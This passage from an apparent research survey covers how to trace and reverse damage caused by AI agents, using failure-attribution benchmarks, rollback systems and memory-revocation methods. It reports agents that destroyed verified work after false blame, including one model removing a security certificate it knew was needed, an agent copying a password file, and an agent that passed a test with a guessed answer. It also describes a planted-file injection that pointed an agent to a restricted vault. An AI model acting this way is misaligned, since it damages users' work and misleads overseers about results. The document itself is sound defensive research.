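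A test of the final state compares the data with what they should be, for example by checking each discount against the customer's contract. It finds wrong cells regardless of what caused them, so it would flag both the 37 cells that still contain the agent's 30% and the 3 that contain the 25% the colleague negotiated. It also passes runs that reached the right result in the wrong way. *GroundEval* (2026) gives the example of a memory system that retrieves a correct fact from the wrong user. The answer needs no correction, but the agent's context now contains information it should never have received, and later steps may use it.

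Another model can read the entire log, which no person will do for every session. It would often find useful evidence, since in 68 of the 95 failed runs, something in the log contradicted the error before the run failed. The agents acted on that evidence in only 7 of those runs. But the model has to infer from text what went wrong, and it can be misled. In both false alarms in the airline study, the judge blamed the agent for something the simulated environment did.

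On the customer sheet, these judges would probably be used together. A person would complain about a price, a test or policy would find the affected cells, and a model would search the log for the step that started the problem. Researchers have measured how well models find that step.

### Finding the step where it started

Researchers call this search failure attribution. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) defined the problem in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* and released Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. They look for the decisive error in each failed run. A step is a decisive error if the run would have succeeded had the agent taken a correct action at that step, with everything before it unchanged and the later steps adjusted accordingly. If several steps qualify, the earliest one counts.

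This is close to what a repair needs, but the benchmark is about why a task failed, while a repair requires finding what caused the damage. An agent can complete its task and still damage something.

In 2025, the best methods identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of runs but the exact step in only 14.2%. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reaches 52.7% for the exact step on the same benchmark. A model links each step to the earlier steps whose content it used, then marks suspicious steps, traces their sources and effects, and chooses among them. In one run, an agent retrieved a table of films at step 12, another compared two rankings at step 16, and the team gave its answer at step 19. The answer was wrong because the comparison had left out *Demon Slayer*, although the film was in the table. DeFA correctly traced the wrong answer to the comparison at step 16.

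DeFA does even better on Who&When Pro, a later benchmark in which researchers deliberately inserted the errors. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out that benchmark's single-agent runs because methods already get nearly all of them right. But the runs are very short, and inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

LongRCA Bench is closer to a long office session. It contains 1,140 failed runs with natural errors, and half of the runs continue for at least 48 steps after the root cause.

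| Benchmark | Errors | Average steps per run | Best exact-step accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 2025 methods | Natural | 22 | 14.2% |
| Who&When, DeFA | Natural | 22 | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro, 300 text runs, DeFA | Inserted | 7.5 across the whole benchmark | 80.3% |
| LongRCA Bench | Natural | 156 | 24.1% |

The 24.1% comes from a method that Zhang, Feng and colleagues designed for the benchmark, running on a small, fast model. The method reached 31.5% with Kimi K3, the best of five models they tried on a 200-run subset. They caution that LongRCA's tasks also differ from Who&When's, so run length may not explain the whole gap.

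Some of the difficulty is that the question itself is ambiguous. When two of LongRCA's human annotators labelled the same run, they chose the same step 40.3% of the time and steps more than 20 apart 38.1% of the time. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts marked every step that they thought had caused the failure in 289 runs. All three agreed on only 16.2% of the marked steps, and 56.1% were marked by only one expert. The paper argues that several answers can be right, because experts have different ideas of how the agent should have done the task. One may expect the agent to search the web first, while another may accept it starting by writing code.

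If that is correct, the models' suggestions are better than their low benchmark scores indicate. The repair is still just as hard, because two defensible roots can preserve different work and the company has to choose between them.

The earliest visible error is also not always the one to remove. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 1,403 errors that agents made while using websites and desktop programs. The agents corrected 725 of them without help, often within a few steps. If an agent sets the discounts to 300%, notices, and fixes them, the sheet needs no repair unless another agent read it before the fix.

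### How far back the cause lies

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a model read the full log of each of the 95 failed runs and recorded the step of the earliest error that led to the failure. The median position of this error was 18% of the way through the run, or about step 18 of a 100-step session. The failure became visible a median of 67% of the run's length later. Most of the agent's work in these runs therefore came after the error, and some of it may be worth keeping.

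Who&When has human labels for 88 of the runs. The model's choice was within one step of the human label in 59% of them. In 37 runs it chose an earlier step than the human label, usually because the agent's plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption that the labelled step acted on. The earlier step is often better for repair, because a re-run from the same plan may repeat the mistake.

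The model also judged that, in 35 of the 95 runs, it would have been enough to restore the agent's own state to just before the origin. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task brief or the rule for when to stop, so a restored agent would have followed the same faulty guidance again. A repair in those cases has to correct the guidance as well as restore the state. In 34 runs, a second, independent fault also contributed to the failure.

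A Claude model made all the annotations, and the study reports no human check of them beyond the comparison with existing labels. The figures of 35 and 56 are the model's judgments from reading logs, and nobody restored the agents to see what happened. None of the runs changed a shared or outside system, so they provide no evidence about undoing damage like that done to the customer sheet.

The human labels have problems too. In 25 of the benchmark's 58 runs from one hand-built system, a content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the program running the experiment then printed a final answer that no agent had written. In 21 of those 25 runs, the human labelers blamed an agent other than the coordinator. Scores on Who&When, including DeFA's, therefore depend partly on such runs.

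### Testing a suspected root

Reading a log can suggest what caused a failure but cannot confirm it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a finished transcript doesn't distinguish the cause from what merely occurred alongside the failure. They call for an experiment that returns to a saved state, changes only the suspected item in what the agent sees, lets the agent continue, and compares the result with a continuation in which nothing was changed. On a copy of the customer sheet, the company could delete the planted sentence from the supplier's document and see whether the agent still chose 30%. *DoVer* (2025) describes a debugging tool that similarly edits the suspected step and replays the run. It tests several suspects because many failures can be repaired in more than one way.

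One successful replay proves little, because agents' results vary so much. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated 54 successful runs three times each with the same settings, and 85 of the 162 attempts failed. A rerun of a failed task can also succeed by chance. When they restarted 536 failed runs from scratch, allowing three attempts each, 6.9% succeeded. One of those tasks was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. The agents never found the data, but in a rerun an agent guessed 30% from general weather patterns, and the automatic test accepted the answer.

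A single intervention repaired 20.15% of failed runs when made at a step that showed symptoms of failure, compared with 3.73% at a random step and 1.31% at the last step. Interventions at steps with symptoms also included advice tailored to the symptom, so the choice of step explains only part of the improvement.

The saved state also has to be complete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored copies of 24 saved states from a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. Copies of the same state always behaved alike, but they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases, and in 20 of 24 when tools failed more often. The snapshots had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved that too, every copy matched the original.

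When tests like these cannot isolate a cause, *CARE* keeps the label "multi-cause or unknown". A repair tool could do the same and pass the case to a person, which would be safer than acting on its best guess.

### The cost of a wrong accusation

If a company blames the wrong step, it may damage correct work. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents respond to false blame. In each of the 365 tasks in its benchmark, CAVE-Bench, the agent has either inherited correct work or just completed it, and then receives a false claim that the work caused a later problem. The workspace contains evidence supporting the work, but the agent can't access the facts that would settle the matter, which may be on a provider's dashboard, for example. The agent should leave the work alone and ask for the missing facts.

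When run in the coding tool Claude Code, 14 models damaged correct work at rates from 12.5% of runs (Claude Sonnet 5) to 60.06% (MiniMax-M2.7). The rate was 19.66% for Claude Opus 5 and 48.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The experimenters measured damage by replaying later events against the final state, so these rates don't depend on a model's opinion.

In one task, an infrastructure leader blamed a website's approved security certificate for a mismatch. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that there was no replacement and that removing the certificate would disable secure connections, but removed it anyway. When the models with the lowest damage rates did damage the work, they had usually first found and cited the evidence for keeping it. It is therefore not enough for an agent to mention the right evidence before it undoes something.

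The source of the false accusation also mattered. When it was in the project's standing context, such as an instruction file, agents accepted it and made the destructive change in 39.7% of runs. A mistaken diagnosis saved in a project file could therefore keep causing damage after the person who wrote it has moved on.

Mao and colleagues also tested safeguards on two models in four agent programs. Without a safeguard, the agents damaged the work in 41.89% of runs. An instruction to find new, checkable evidence in the workspace before reversing verified work reduced this to 13.15%. A gate that blocked irreversible actions when the recent transcript looked like a false confession or a failure to use the evidence reduced it to 10.82%. However, every accusation in the benchmark was false and the deciding facts were always outside the workspace, so a rule that demands evidence from the workspace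 was bound to do well. The experiment doesn't show how often the same safeguards would block a repair that the company needed.

Retro has no safeguard of this kind. If the administrator names the wrong action, the correct work goes every time.

### Too early or too late

Suppose the log of the first agent's session on the customer sheet looks like this. At step 1, the manager asks the agent to merge duplicate customers and apply a new price memo. At step 5, the agent merges 20 pairs of duplicates correctly. At step 9, it reads the memo, which offers 30% on clearance stock, and writes in its plan that the standard discount is 30%. At step 12, it changes the 40 discounts. At step 15, it copies the 30% from its plan into its memory. Later, the second agent sends its 12 quotes.

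| Root chosen | Good work lost | Harm left in place |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1, the manager's request | The 20 merges, and any later work that relied on them | None from this mistake |
| Step 9, the misreading | None | None, once people have dealt with the sent quotes and the negotiated discounts |
| Step 12, the bulk edit | None | The memory note, and the plan if the agent continues |
| The 12 quotes | None | The wrong discounts in the sheet, and the note |

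Selective re-execution can reduce the harm from choosing too early. If the company replaces the manager's request with a clearer one and re-runs the session, the agent will merge the duplicates again, but it may keep a different row from each pair. The phone numbers that the colleague corrected may then have no row to go in.

Choosing too late an action as the root is a harder mistake to notice. If the bulk edit is treated as the root, the sheet looks fully repaired, but the note remains, and the next agent to read it may apply the 30% again. By then, colleagues will have done more work on the sheet.

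Failure-attribution benchmarks score a guess by whether it matches the labelled step or by how many steps away it is, so they don't capture this trade-off. Steps 9 and 12 are three apart, and choosing between them affects one note and one line of a plan. Steps 5 and 9 are four apart, but choosing step 5 as the root would also remove 20 correct merges. A repair tool with a good dependency graph could list what each candidate root would change before changing anything. The company could safely move the root back from step 12 to step 9, since that discards nothing of value. Before moving it further back, someone should check whether the merges were wrong too.

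## Reversing direct effects: what agent runtimes can undo

Once a company has chosen the root action, the repair must reverse what that action changed. Retro rolls each affected file back to a checkpoint and then repeats the legitimate writes made since. Agent runtimes rarely keep the records needed to repeat other people's writes, so they use simpler methods: they restore a saved version, apply an operation that cancels the bad one, or ask an agent to clean up.

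### Three ways to reverse a change

The runtime can restore a saved version if it has a copy from before the bad action. It stops further changes, replaces the current version with the copy, and checks that the restored version matches the copy. This is the most dependable method when the damage is complicated, because nobody has to understand what the agent did. The amount of good work lost depends on what the copy contains. Restoring a copy of the whole customer sheet would bring back the old phone numbers, while restoring separate copies of the 40 changed cells would not. The method fails if the copy is incomplete or if the agent was able to delete it.

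An inverse operation cancels an earlier one, for example by deleting a file that the agent created. The runtime needs a record of the original action, including its arguments and usually the old values. It finds the matching inverse, fills in the details, runs it, and checks the result. An inverse can leave the rest of the system alone, so it could remove an action from the middle of a history. But the right inverse may depend on what has happened since. Suppose the agent added 20 percentage points to the discounts, and three were later negotiated to 25%. Subtracting 20 would return the 37 untouched cells to 10%, but it would also cut the three negotiated discounts to 5%, which nobody chose. A safer inverse would change only the cells that still contain 30% and report the other three.

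In an agent-planned cleanup, the agent needs a description of the harm and tools that can fix it. It inspects the current state, writes a plan, carries it out and checks the result. This can work even when nobody saved a copy or wrote an inverse action, such as when a confidential file was sent to the wrong chat channel. But a model is again changing live data, so the cleanup can cause new damage, and two attempts at it may end in different states.

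### GoEx: act now, review later

GoEx, a research system from April 2024, brought undo into the design of agent runtimes. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *GOEX* that people can often judge the result of an agent's action more easily than the code or commands they usually approve beforehand. They concede that the process may matter more for something like an audit report. Reviewing afterwards is acceptable only if the person can undo the action or tolerate its worst outcome.

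Keeping a saved version for every action would use a lot of resources, so Patil and colleagues propose grouping actions into commits, points at which the system can save its state or return to it. Which actions belong together would depend partly on whether their order matters. Correcting a phone number and changing a discount give the same sheet in either order, so a runtime could undo one and keep the other. Order does matter when an agent changes a discount and then calculates a quote from it. Patil and colleagues suggest that such properties might allow selective undo within a group, but they give no procedure for it. In the database part of GoEx, a commit means only that the user has decided to keep the changes.

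How GoEx undoes an action depends on where the action took place.

GoEx can restore earlier versions of files with the version-control program Git, and it restricts the agent to one directory that Git already tracks. Alternatively, the model writes an undo command along with the original command. GoEx then runs both on a copy of the directory in an isolated container and compares the contents before and after.

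GoEx has two ways to undo an agent's database changes. It can hold a transaction open, so that none of the changes become permanent until the user accepts them. The database then guarantees the undo, but other users may have to wait. Alternatively, GoEx can apply the change immediately and have the model write a reverse operation. Other people can then keep working, but the reverse operation may be wrong. GoEx tests it on a miniature database that the model makes up, because copying the whole database would be slow.

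In the second option, the model writes the reversal from the original operation and the schema, which lists the tables and columns but not their values. If an agent overwrites 40 different discounts in the customer sheet with 30%, nobody can work out the old discounts from those two inputs. The test might not reveal the problem, because the model could give every made-up customer the same old discount and then write a reversal that restores it. A runtime would avoid this by saving the old values before the change, as the recording requirements above specify.

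**Web services.** GoEx looks up the reverse of a call in a table. If there is no entry, the model proposes a reverse call, and GoEx records whether it worked. This is meant to limit the model to one mistake per call, but even one failed undo on production data may be too many. Developers can instead fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to calls they know are reversible. The name of a call is often not enough to identify its reverse. Reversing a sent Slack message, for example, requires knowing which message to delete, or how many. To make deleting an email reversible, the runtime could save its own copy first.

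For actions it can't undo, GoEx relies on damage confinement, which limits in advance what the agent can access. For example, a user might let an agent read email but not send it. The implementation is crude. It searches the user's request for the name of a service and releases only the matching credentials, so a request to send a Slack message doesn't expose the user's bank account. This would not have protected the customer sheet, because an agent with legitimate access could still change every discount in it.

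Patil and colleagues described the design and released the software but reported no experiments. They did not measure how often a model writes a correct undo, how long other users wait for an open transaction, or whether people notice bad results when they review them. GoEx also has no procedure for finding and redoing later work that relied on an undone action. Services would have to provide some of the help themselves, and the paper suggests that they offer previews of changes before they take effect and session identifiers for finding and rolling back what a particular agent session did.

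### Rewinding the agent and its files together

Later systems have mostly focused on restoring saved versions. *AgentRewind*, from August 2026, describes a system that saves the agent's context and workspace files in a checkpoint at every model call. The agent has two additional tools, one that lists the checkpoints and one that returns to a chosen checkpoint with a note about what went wrong. When the agent uses the second tool, the software ends the current run, restores the files and the context, adds the note, and lets the agent continue.

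When an agent resumes from a checkpoint, the software loads the earlier steps from its log instead of repeating them, so an email sent before the checkpoint doesn't go out twice. An email sent after the checkpoint stays in the recipient's inbox, and the agent may send another.

The system's developers tested it on 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements that a program checked in order. After a failed submission, the agent learned only which requirement had failed first.

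| What the agent does after a failed submission | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continues from where it is | 62.2% of tasks completed | 33.7% |
| Starts again from the beginning, with notes | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Can return to a checkpoint, with notes | 87.8% | 51.2% |

The experimenters then tested GPT-5.4 with one part of the system removed at a time. When a rewind restored the files but not the context, the agent completed 65.9% of the tasks. When it restored the context but not the files, the agent completed 43.9%, well below the 62.2% it completed with no rewind. The restored context described the files as they had been earlier, but the changes from the abandoned attempt were still on disk. A repair would create the same mismatch if it returned the first agent's context to the moment before its bulk edit but left 30% in the cells.

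One task shows what this kind of rewind can save. The agent had to repair a library for reading astronomical images, then build a catalog of test files without altering six deliberately broken ones. It repaired the library correctly but ran the catalog program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the six files with valid ones. An agent that continued from there made new broken files, but their contents differed from the originals and it failed the task. An agent that started again got the originals back but lost its repairs, and none of its 26 attempts met every requirement. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the moment before it ran the catalog program, kept the repaired library, and met all ten requirements.

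This worked because everything worth keeping came before the mistake. AgentRewind reverts every later change in the workspace, so if a colleague had fixed another file after the catalog program ran, the rewind would have removed that fix too. The benchmark doesn't test this case because each agent works alone.

The rewind also covers only the workspace. It doesn't restore running programs, and it cannot undo network requests or changes in outside services. It deliberately leaves some local files as they are, including Git's internal records and files that hold secrets. *AgentRewind* mentions DeltaBox, a system that can return both files and running programs to an earlier state, but it too returns them all to the same moment.

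### Checkpoints in commercial tools

Commercial tools offer narrower forms of rewind. The details here come from their makers' documentation as of late 2025, and the products may have changed since.

Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code saved a checkpoint at each user prompt and let the user restore the files, the conversation or both. The checkpoints covered edits the agent made with its file-editing tools but not changes made by shell commands, so rewinding would not restore a file the agent had deleted with `rm`. They also generally did not include edits made outside the current session, whether by people or by other sessions. Anthropic told users to keep using version control for permanent history.

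The code editor Cursor took local snapshots of its agent's changes to a project. The snapshots were separate from Git and did not track the user's own edits.

Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a toolkit for building agents, let a developer rewind a session to before a chosen request, which undid that request and all later ones. This restored the session's own data and files, but not data shared across a user's sessions or the whole application, and not anything in outside systems. An agent built with ADK could therefore lose all record of editing the customer sheet while the sheet still contained 30%. Erasing the agent's record but leaving its changes in place did worst in the AgentRewind experiment, although that experiment used different software and tasks.

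The data-backup company Rubrik sells Agent Rewind, which is unrelated to the research system. Rubrik said in its August 2025 announcement that the product links an agent's changes to the prompts and plans behind them and can reverse changes to files, databases, configurations and code repositories. This is the company's description of its product, not a test result.

### Undo as part of trying a fix

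In the systems above, undo follows a mistake in the agent's main task. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) instead uses undo to let agents experiment with repairs to cloud services. Separate agents detect a failure, diagnose it and try to fix it, and an undo agent reverses a fix that didn't work. The undo agent uses a stack to reverse the most recent action first. If the fixing agent restarts a service and then changes a setting, the undo agent restores the setting before it deals with the restart. The system can then try something else from a state no worse than the one it started in, a property called transactional no-regression.

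STRATUS fixed failures at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents on two test suites, AIOpsLab and ITBench. Chen and co-workers credit the no-regression property with improving the results, but the comparison with earlier agents is between whole systems, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of undo. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of cloud software research, counts this property as a rollback mechanism. It finds that the evidence for rollback and similar practices in agent applications comes mainly from code repositories and test environments, with only one study from production.

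A stack suits a short series of commands that may depend on one another, because it removes each command before the ones it was built on. It doesn't suit the customer sheet, because the undo agent would have to reverse everything recorded after the bulk edit before it could reverse the edit itself. If the stack held only the agent's actions, the colleague's phone numbers would survive, but it would still be unclear what to do with the negotiated discounts.

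### Cleaning up by written rule

Restoring and reversing both require preparation for the particular change. *AIR* (Agent Incident Response; Xiao, Sun and Chen, ICML 2026) relies on the agent's ordinary tools instead. Developers write a rule for each type of incident. The rule names the tool that triggers a check, describes the incident in plain language, and gives the agent cleanup instructions.

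In one AIR example, a user asks an agent for a report on a computer's configuration, and the agent copies the system's password file into its working folder. This triggers the rule for copied sensitive files, so the agent confirms that the file is there, deletes the copy, and looks for other exposed files. AIR then ends the original task and has the agent write a new rule to block similar plans in future.

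Xiao and colleagues tested AIR with GPT-5 running three types of agent: one that wrote code, one that did simulated household tasks, and one that used a web browser. They judged by hand whether each cleanup had succeeded.

For the coding agent, 18 of the 25 incident types were treated as impossible to reverse, including deleting sensitive files or posting them online. These accounted for 445 of the 567 incidents. The agent cleaned up the other 122, which included unsafe software installations and copied files, so the high success rate applies to about a fifth of the incidents. Some of the deletions might have been reversible if the runtime had saved the files beforehand.

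For the other two agents, the experimenters compared cleanup with and without the written instructions. The household agent succeeded in 92.3% of cases with instructions and 81.0% without, and the browser agent in 97.7% and 76.6%. The browser comparison probably overstates the benefit because the percentages have different denominators. The 97.7% corresponds to 43 of the 44 incidents that AIR detected, whereas the 76.6% corresponds to 36 of all 47 incidents. With instructions, the success rate across all 47 was 91.5%. Instructions still seem to help considerably, which makes sense because an agent without them has to work out both what happened and what a good repair would be.

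Models can also write the rules, though less reliably. With model-written rules, cleanup succeeded in 88.8% of household cases and 84.6% of browser cases. Some of these rules required the agent to restore a deleted file when no copy existed.

AIR raised no false alarms on 85 safe tasks. This is weaker evidence for the browser agent, which completed only 8 of its 35 safe tasks and so had fewer chances to trigger a false alarm.

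Two features of the design limit what the results show about later repair. First, AIR checks for an incident immediately after each tool call, and checking and cleaning up together took an average of 17 to 38 seconds, depending on the agent. Nobody had time to build on the damage, and the experiments included no later work that a cleanup could harm. Second, a cleanup doesn't have to restore the earlier state. When the browser agent opens a phishing email, the rule requires it to delete the message, which leaves the mailbox with one email fewer than before the mistake. If the message was wrongly identified as phishing, deleting it does damage.

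### What people want from a cleanup

An agent that plans its own cleanup has to choose how much to change. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (ICLR, 2026), Li, CH-Wang and colleagues asked people which repairs they preferred. They had a model write 775 scenarios in which an agent had caused harm, along with possible recovery plans. Twenty people with programming skills compared plans and explained their choices. The researchers turned these explanations into eight qualities for rating plans, such as speed, focus and communication with those affected.

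In the main study, 230 people read pairs of plans, rated each plan from 1 to 5 on the eight qualities, and picked the one they would want if the harm had happened to them. The paper's current version reports 1,130 such judgments, but the abstract on the conference's site gives 1,150.

People preferred quick plans that kept to the main problem. With the other ratings equal, an extra point for speed raised by about 29% the odds that a person would choose a plan, and an extra point for focus raised them by about 28%. An extra point for comprehensiveness, meaning how fully the plan dealt with all the harm, lowered the odds by about 27%. The other five qualities had no clear effect overall.

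The priorities also depended on the setting. Focus gained the most importance in scenarios about managing cloud computing's energy use, followed by those about online gaming communities. Communication and preventing a recurrence gained the most importance in scenarios where the agent had been giving people access to computer systems. People gave more weight to respecting the user's choices in scenarios about mental-health support.

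These preferences favor targeted repair but don't establish how thorough it should be. A fast, focused plan for the customer sheet might correct the discounts but leave the note "standard discount is 30%" in the first agent's memory. Someone reading a short description might well prefer that plan, especially if the description didn't mention that other agents read the note. It would be safer to use people's preferences to choose among plans that remove the same damage, such as one that notifies every customer and one that notifies only those with wrong quotes.

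Two people independently judged 130 of the pairs, and their agreement was low, at 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Li and colleagues see this as real disagreement about values, not a fault in the method. It could be some of both, since the participants were comparing plans on paper for systems they had never used. Either way, a company could not rely on one average preference to decide what its own staff would accept.

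The researchers then tested whether the preferences could improve real cleanups. Their benchmark, BackBench, contains 50 tasks on Linux desktops where an agent has already done harm. In one, the agent has posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee information in a company's general chat channel instead of the private accounting channel. In the cleanup the paper illustrates, the agent deletes the message, checks that only the accounting team can open the file, posts it again in the right channel, and explains the mistake.

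Claude Sonnet 4.5 either attempted each task directly or first wrote ten plans and carried out the one another model chose. When a small model trained on the human judgments chose the plan, people watching videos of the results preferred the planned cleanup to the direct attempt an estimated 67% of the time. When a larger model without that training chose using the list of eight qualities, the estimate was 61%. The advantage was greatest when the agent had only 15 steps to finish.

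Choosing among several plans therefore seems worthwhile, but the scores show only which cleanup people preferred, not how many of the 50 harms were fully repaired. The agent also started with a description of the harm it had caused, so the test didn't include the difficult search for the root action.

### What none of the systems does

The table compares the systems with Retro on the two abilities that selective repair most needs.

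| System | What it can undo | Can it remove one action from the middle of a history? | Does it re-run later work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retro, for comparison | Changes on one Linux machine | Yes | Yes, where the inputs changed |
| GoEx | Files in one directory, database changes, and web calls with a known reverse | Perhaps, with a reverse operation; nobody has tested this | No |
| AgentRewind | The agent's context and workspace files | No, it also removes everything later | No, the agent continues afresh |
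| Claude Code and Cursor (late 2025) | The agent's edits to project files, plus the conversation in Claude Code | No | No |
| Google ADK (late 2025) | Data and files belonging to one session | No | No |
| STRATUS | The commands in a failed fix | No, it starts with the latest | No, it tries another fix |
| AIR | Whatever the agent's tools can repair right after a step | Not designed for it; it deals with the latest step | No, it ends the task |
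| Harm recovery (Li and colleagues) | Whatever the chosen plan covers | Only if the plan happens to do so | Only if the plan includes it |

Rubrik's product is missing because the company's description isn't enough to fill in the last two columns.

None of the agent systems both removes one old action and re-runs what depended on it. Removal alone can be fairly easy, as Sah and colleagues found when the later change was in a different part of the agent's set-up. When both changes are in the same part, a runtime needs information about how the later one depended on the earlier one.

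The wider literature has the same gap. *Always-On Agents* surveyed 435 works and found 269 that deal with retrieving an agent's stored information, but only 27 with any rollback mechanism. None of the 435 reports how often recovery succeeded after the stored information had become corrupted, or what resources it required. *Always-On Agents* describes its counts as estimates, not a census of the field. But most of its search rounds targeted rollback, deletion and related subjects, so the low count is unlikely to come from a lack of searching.

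## Cleaning the agent's memory and redoing what relied on it

Researchers have come closest to full selective repair with the agent's own memory. A few systems remove a bad memory, trace what the agent derived from it, and redo only the affected part. Memory is an easier place to start than a shared sheet because the runtime handles every write and can record where each item came from.

### Why deleting the note is not enough

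Suppose nobody notices the note "standard discount is 30%" for a month. Meanwhile, the first agent copies it into a weekly summary of pricing rules and uses it to plan the summer renewals. It also works out a price for one customer and saves it as another note, "Harbor Foods renews at $700 a month". Deleting the original note would leave the summary, the plan and the price in place, and a search for "30%" would miss the price. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, Ohrimenko (2026) reports a similar problem in chat histories, where removing only the messages that match a deletion request leaves the information in later messages that depended on them.

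Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, planted secrets in ten long conversations and had a language model write memories of them. They then made each original message permanently unreadable but left the memories derived from it. Someone with access to the files could still recover 67 of the 71 secrets.

An agent will also use such leftovers when it answers. Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026), in *AfterDeleteBench*, deleted a message containing a made-up code but kept a summary built from it. Asked a single question, a small open model gave the code in about two-thirds of cases. A matched agent that had never received the code never produced it. The summary repeated the message word for word, which made the code easy to recover. But three models also rebuilt a code in 62–99% of cases when the memory held only its parts, in separate records, and the rule for combining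 them. Removing every summary that drew on the deleted message, and rebuilding it from the remaining messages, stopped the recoveries.

Many memory systems mark an outdated item as revoked and keep it for the record. This works only if the software checks the mark whenever the agent reads its memory. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) loaded five memory systems with an old policy and its replacement. Two of them returned both policies and ranked the revoked one higher, though one did so only after a change to its default settings. In 43.1% of 1,620 trials, agents using these two systems took the unsafe action that the old policy allowed. They never did so when the system filtered out revoked items first.

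### Revoking the descendants and rewriting them

Uyar, in *Selective Revocation and Replay*, built a repair that follows these traces. The agent can search and read local documents, and it carries information from one session to the next either as separate memory entries or as a rolling summary that it keeps rewriting. Each object in the log, whether a user's message, a tool result or a memory, lists its parents, meaning the objects it came from. Once someone names a suspicious root, the repair proceeds as follows:

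1. It follows the parent links forward to find every memory that descends from the root.
2. It revokes those memories, so the agent stops using them.
3. It re-runs the affected memory writes, leaving out revoked parents or substituting their rewritten versions.
4. If it cannot clean a write's inputs, it returns the whole memory to an earlier checkpoint and replays everything after that.

The fallback is necessary because a bad memory can change what the agent does as well as what it writes. If the note led the agent to open a particular file, the log does not show which file the agent would have opened without the note.

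Uyar gives a short proof that, under four assumptions, the repaired memory is independent of the revoked roots. Revoking the roots' descendants cuts every path from the roots to the agent's future memory. The re-run writes use only clean inputs, so their results don't depend on the roots either.

| Assumption | Why the proof needs it | How it could fail for the 30% note |
|---|---|---|
| All influence between sessions passes through recorded objects | Revocation can cut only the paths that appear in the log | The agent's software also keeps a buffer of recent chat outside the log |
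| The parent links are complete | A descendant with a missing link would stay active | The weekly summary lists the price memo as a source but not the note |
| The suspected roots include every true root | The repair leaves alone anything that descends only from a root nobody named | A second agent saved its own copy of the 30% from the sheet |
| Re-running a write on the same inputs gives the same result | The proof concludes that the re-run rebuilds the same clean memory | The model writes a slightly different note each time |

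Naming too many roots adds work, but the proof still holds. Independence does not require re-runs to be identical. Ameur and colleagues prove a related result in which the model may write something different each time, as long as the randomness is independent of the root. A real model's rewritten memory could therefore be free of the bad note's influence without matching what the agent would have written originally.

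Their version also assumes that the original inputs are independent of one another, which is doubtful in an office. Suppose a colleague sees the agent's 30% and later types "give them our usual 30%". The log records this message as a new input with no parents, so the repair keeps it, and the agent may save the 30% again.

### How well the rewriting worked

Uyar's main tests used a deterministic, rule-based stand-in for the language model. They consisted of eight chains of tasks, each with four sessions. In the first session, a document introduced a malicious instruction, and in the second, the agent gathered useful information. After the repair, the third session tested whether the attack still worked, and the fourth tested whether the agent remembered the useful facts. Uyar ran each chain with both kinds of memory and with an explicit and a stealthy attack. The stealthy attack had little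 lasting effect even without a repair, so the comparison below covers only the explicit one.

| Method | Does the attack still work? | Useful facts retained | Model calls, separate entries | Model calls, rolling summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery | Yes | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Delete the root, or reset the memory | No | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Revoke descendants without rewriting | No | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Roll back and replay everything since | No | 0.75 | 17 | 17 |
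| Selective replay | No | 0.75 | 9 | 17 |

Revoking the descendants was enough to stop the attack, but the agent kept the useful facts only when the repair also rewrote memories. With separate entries, selective replay retained as much as the full rollback and used 9 calls instead of 17. Agents that received no repair made 8 calls after detection, so selective repair seems to have added only one call and the rollback nine.

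Selective replay saved nothing with a rolling summary, because it fell back to the full rollback every time. A summary mixes many sources, so one bad source affects all of it. Ameur and colleagues estimate that if a company forgets a random share p of the messages, a memory written from f messages survives with probability (1 − p)^f. With p at 1%, a memory written from 4 messages has a 3.9% chance of being lost, and one written from 100 has a 63% chance. In their experiment, forgetting 1% of messages removed 73.0% of memories when the model summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it wrote from four messages at a time. The shorter memories also led to better answers. An agent whose memory may need repair should therefore save many small notes, each from a few sources.

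Uyar then tried two of the chains with a real model, qwen2.5:14b, running each three times with repair and three times without. All six unrepaired runs kept following the malicious instruction, while all six repaired runs stopped following it, answered the follow-up question correctly and retained the useful fact. In the travel case, a planted file contained an instruction to consult `restricted/vault.txt` about reimbursements. The agent saved that instruction along with a useful fact, that contractors can spend $45 a day on meals. The repair revoked four memories and re-ran two writes. The agent then used the public travel policy and retained the meal limit.

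The two chains, both with separate memory entries, were the strongest cases for the method. Live runs with rolling summaries were less stable. Six successes show that the procedure can work with a real model, but they are weak evidence of how often it would.

### Tracing a bad memory through plans and answers

Uyar repairs only what the agent will remember in future. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also corrects the answer that the bad memory caused. The repair starts from a failed session and a list of memories that someone has identified as faulty. It builds a graph with typed links, such as "this memory supported that claim" or "this step produced that memory". When the software traces the damage, it does not treat one step as dependent on another merely because it came later.

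Consider the session in which the first agent priced the Harbor Foods renewal. The undiscounted price is $1,000 a month, so the correct answer at 10% off is $900. The agent had two notes in memory: N, the bad note about 30%, and K, "Harbor Foods renews in June". In simplified form, the session went like this:

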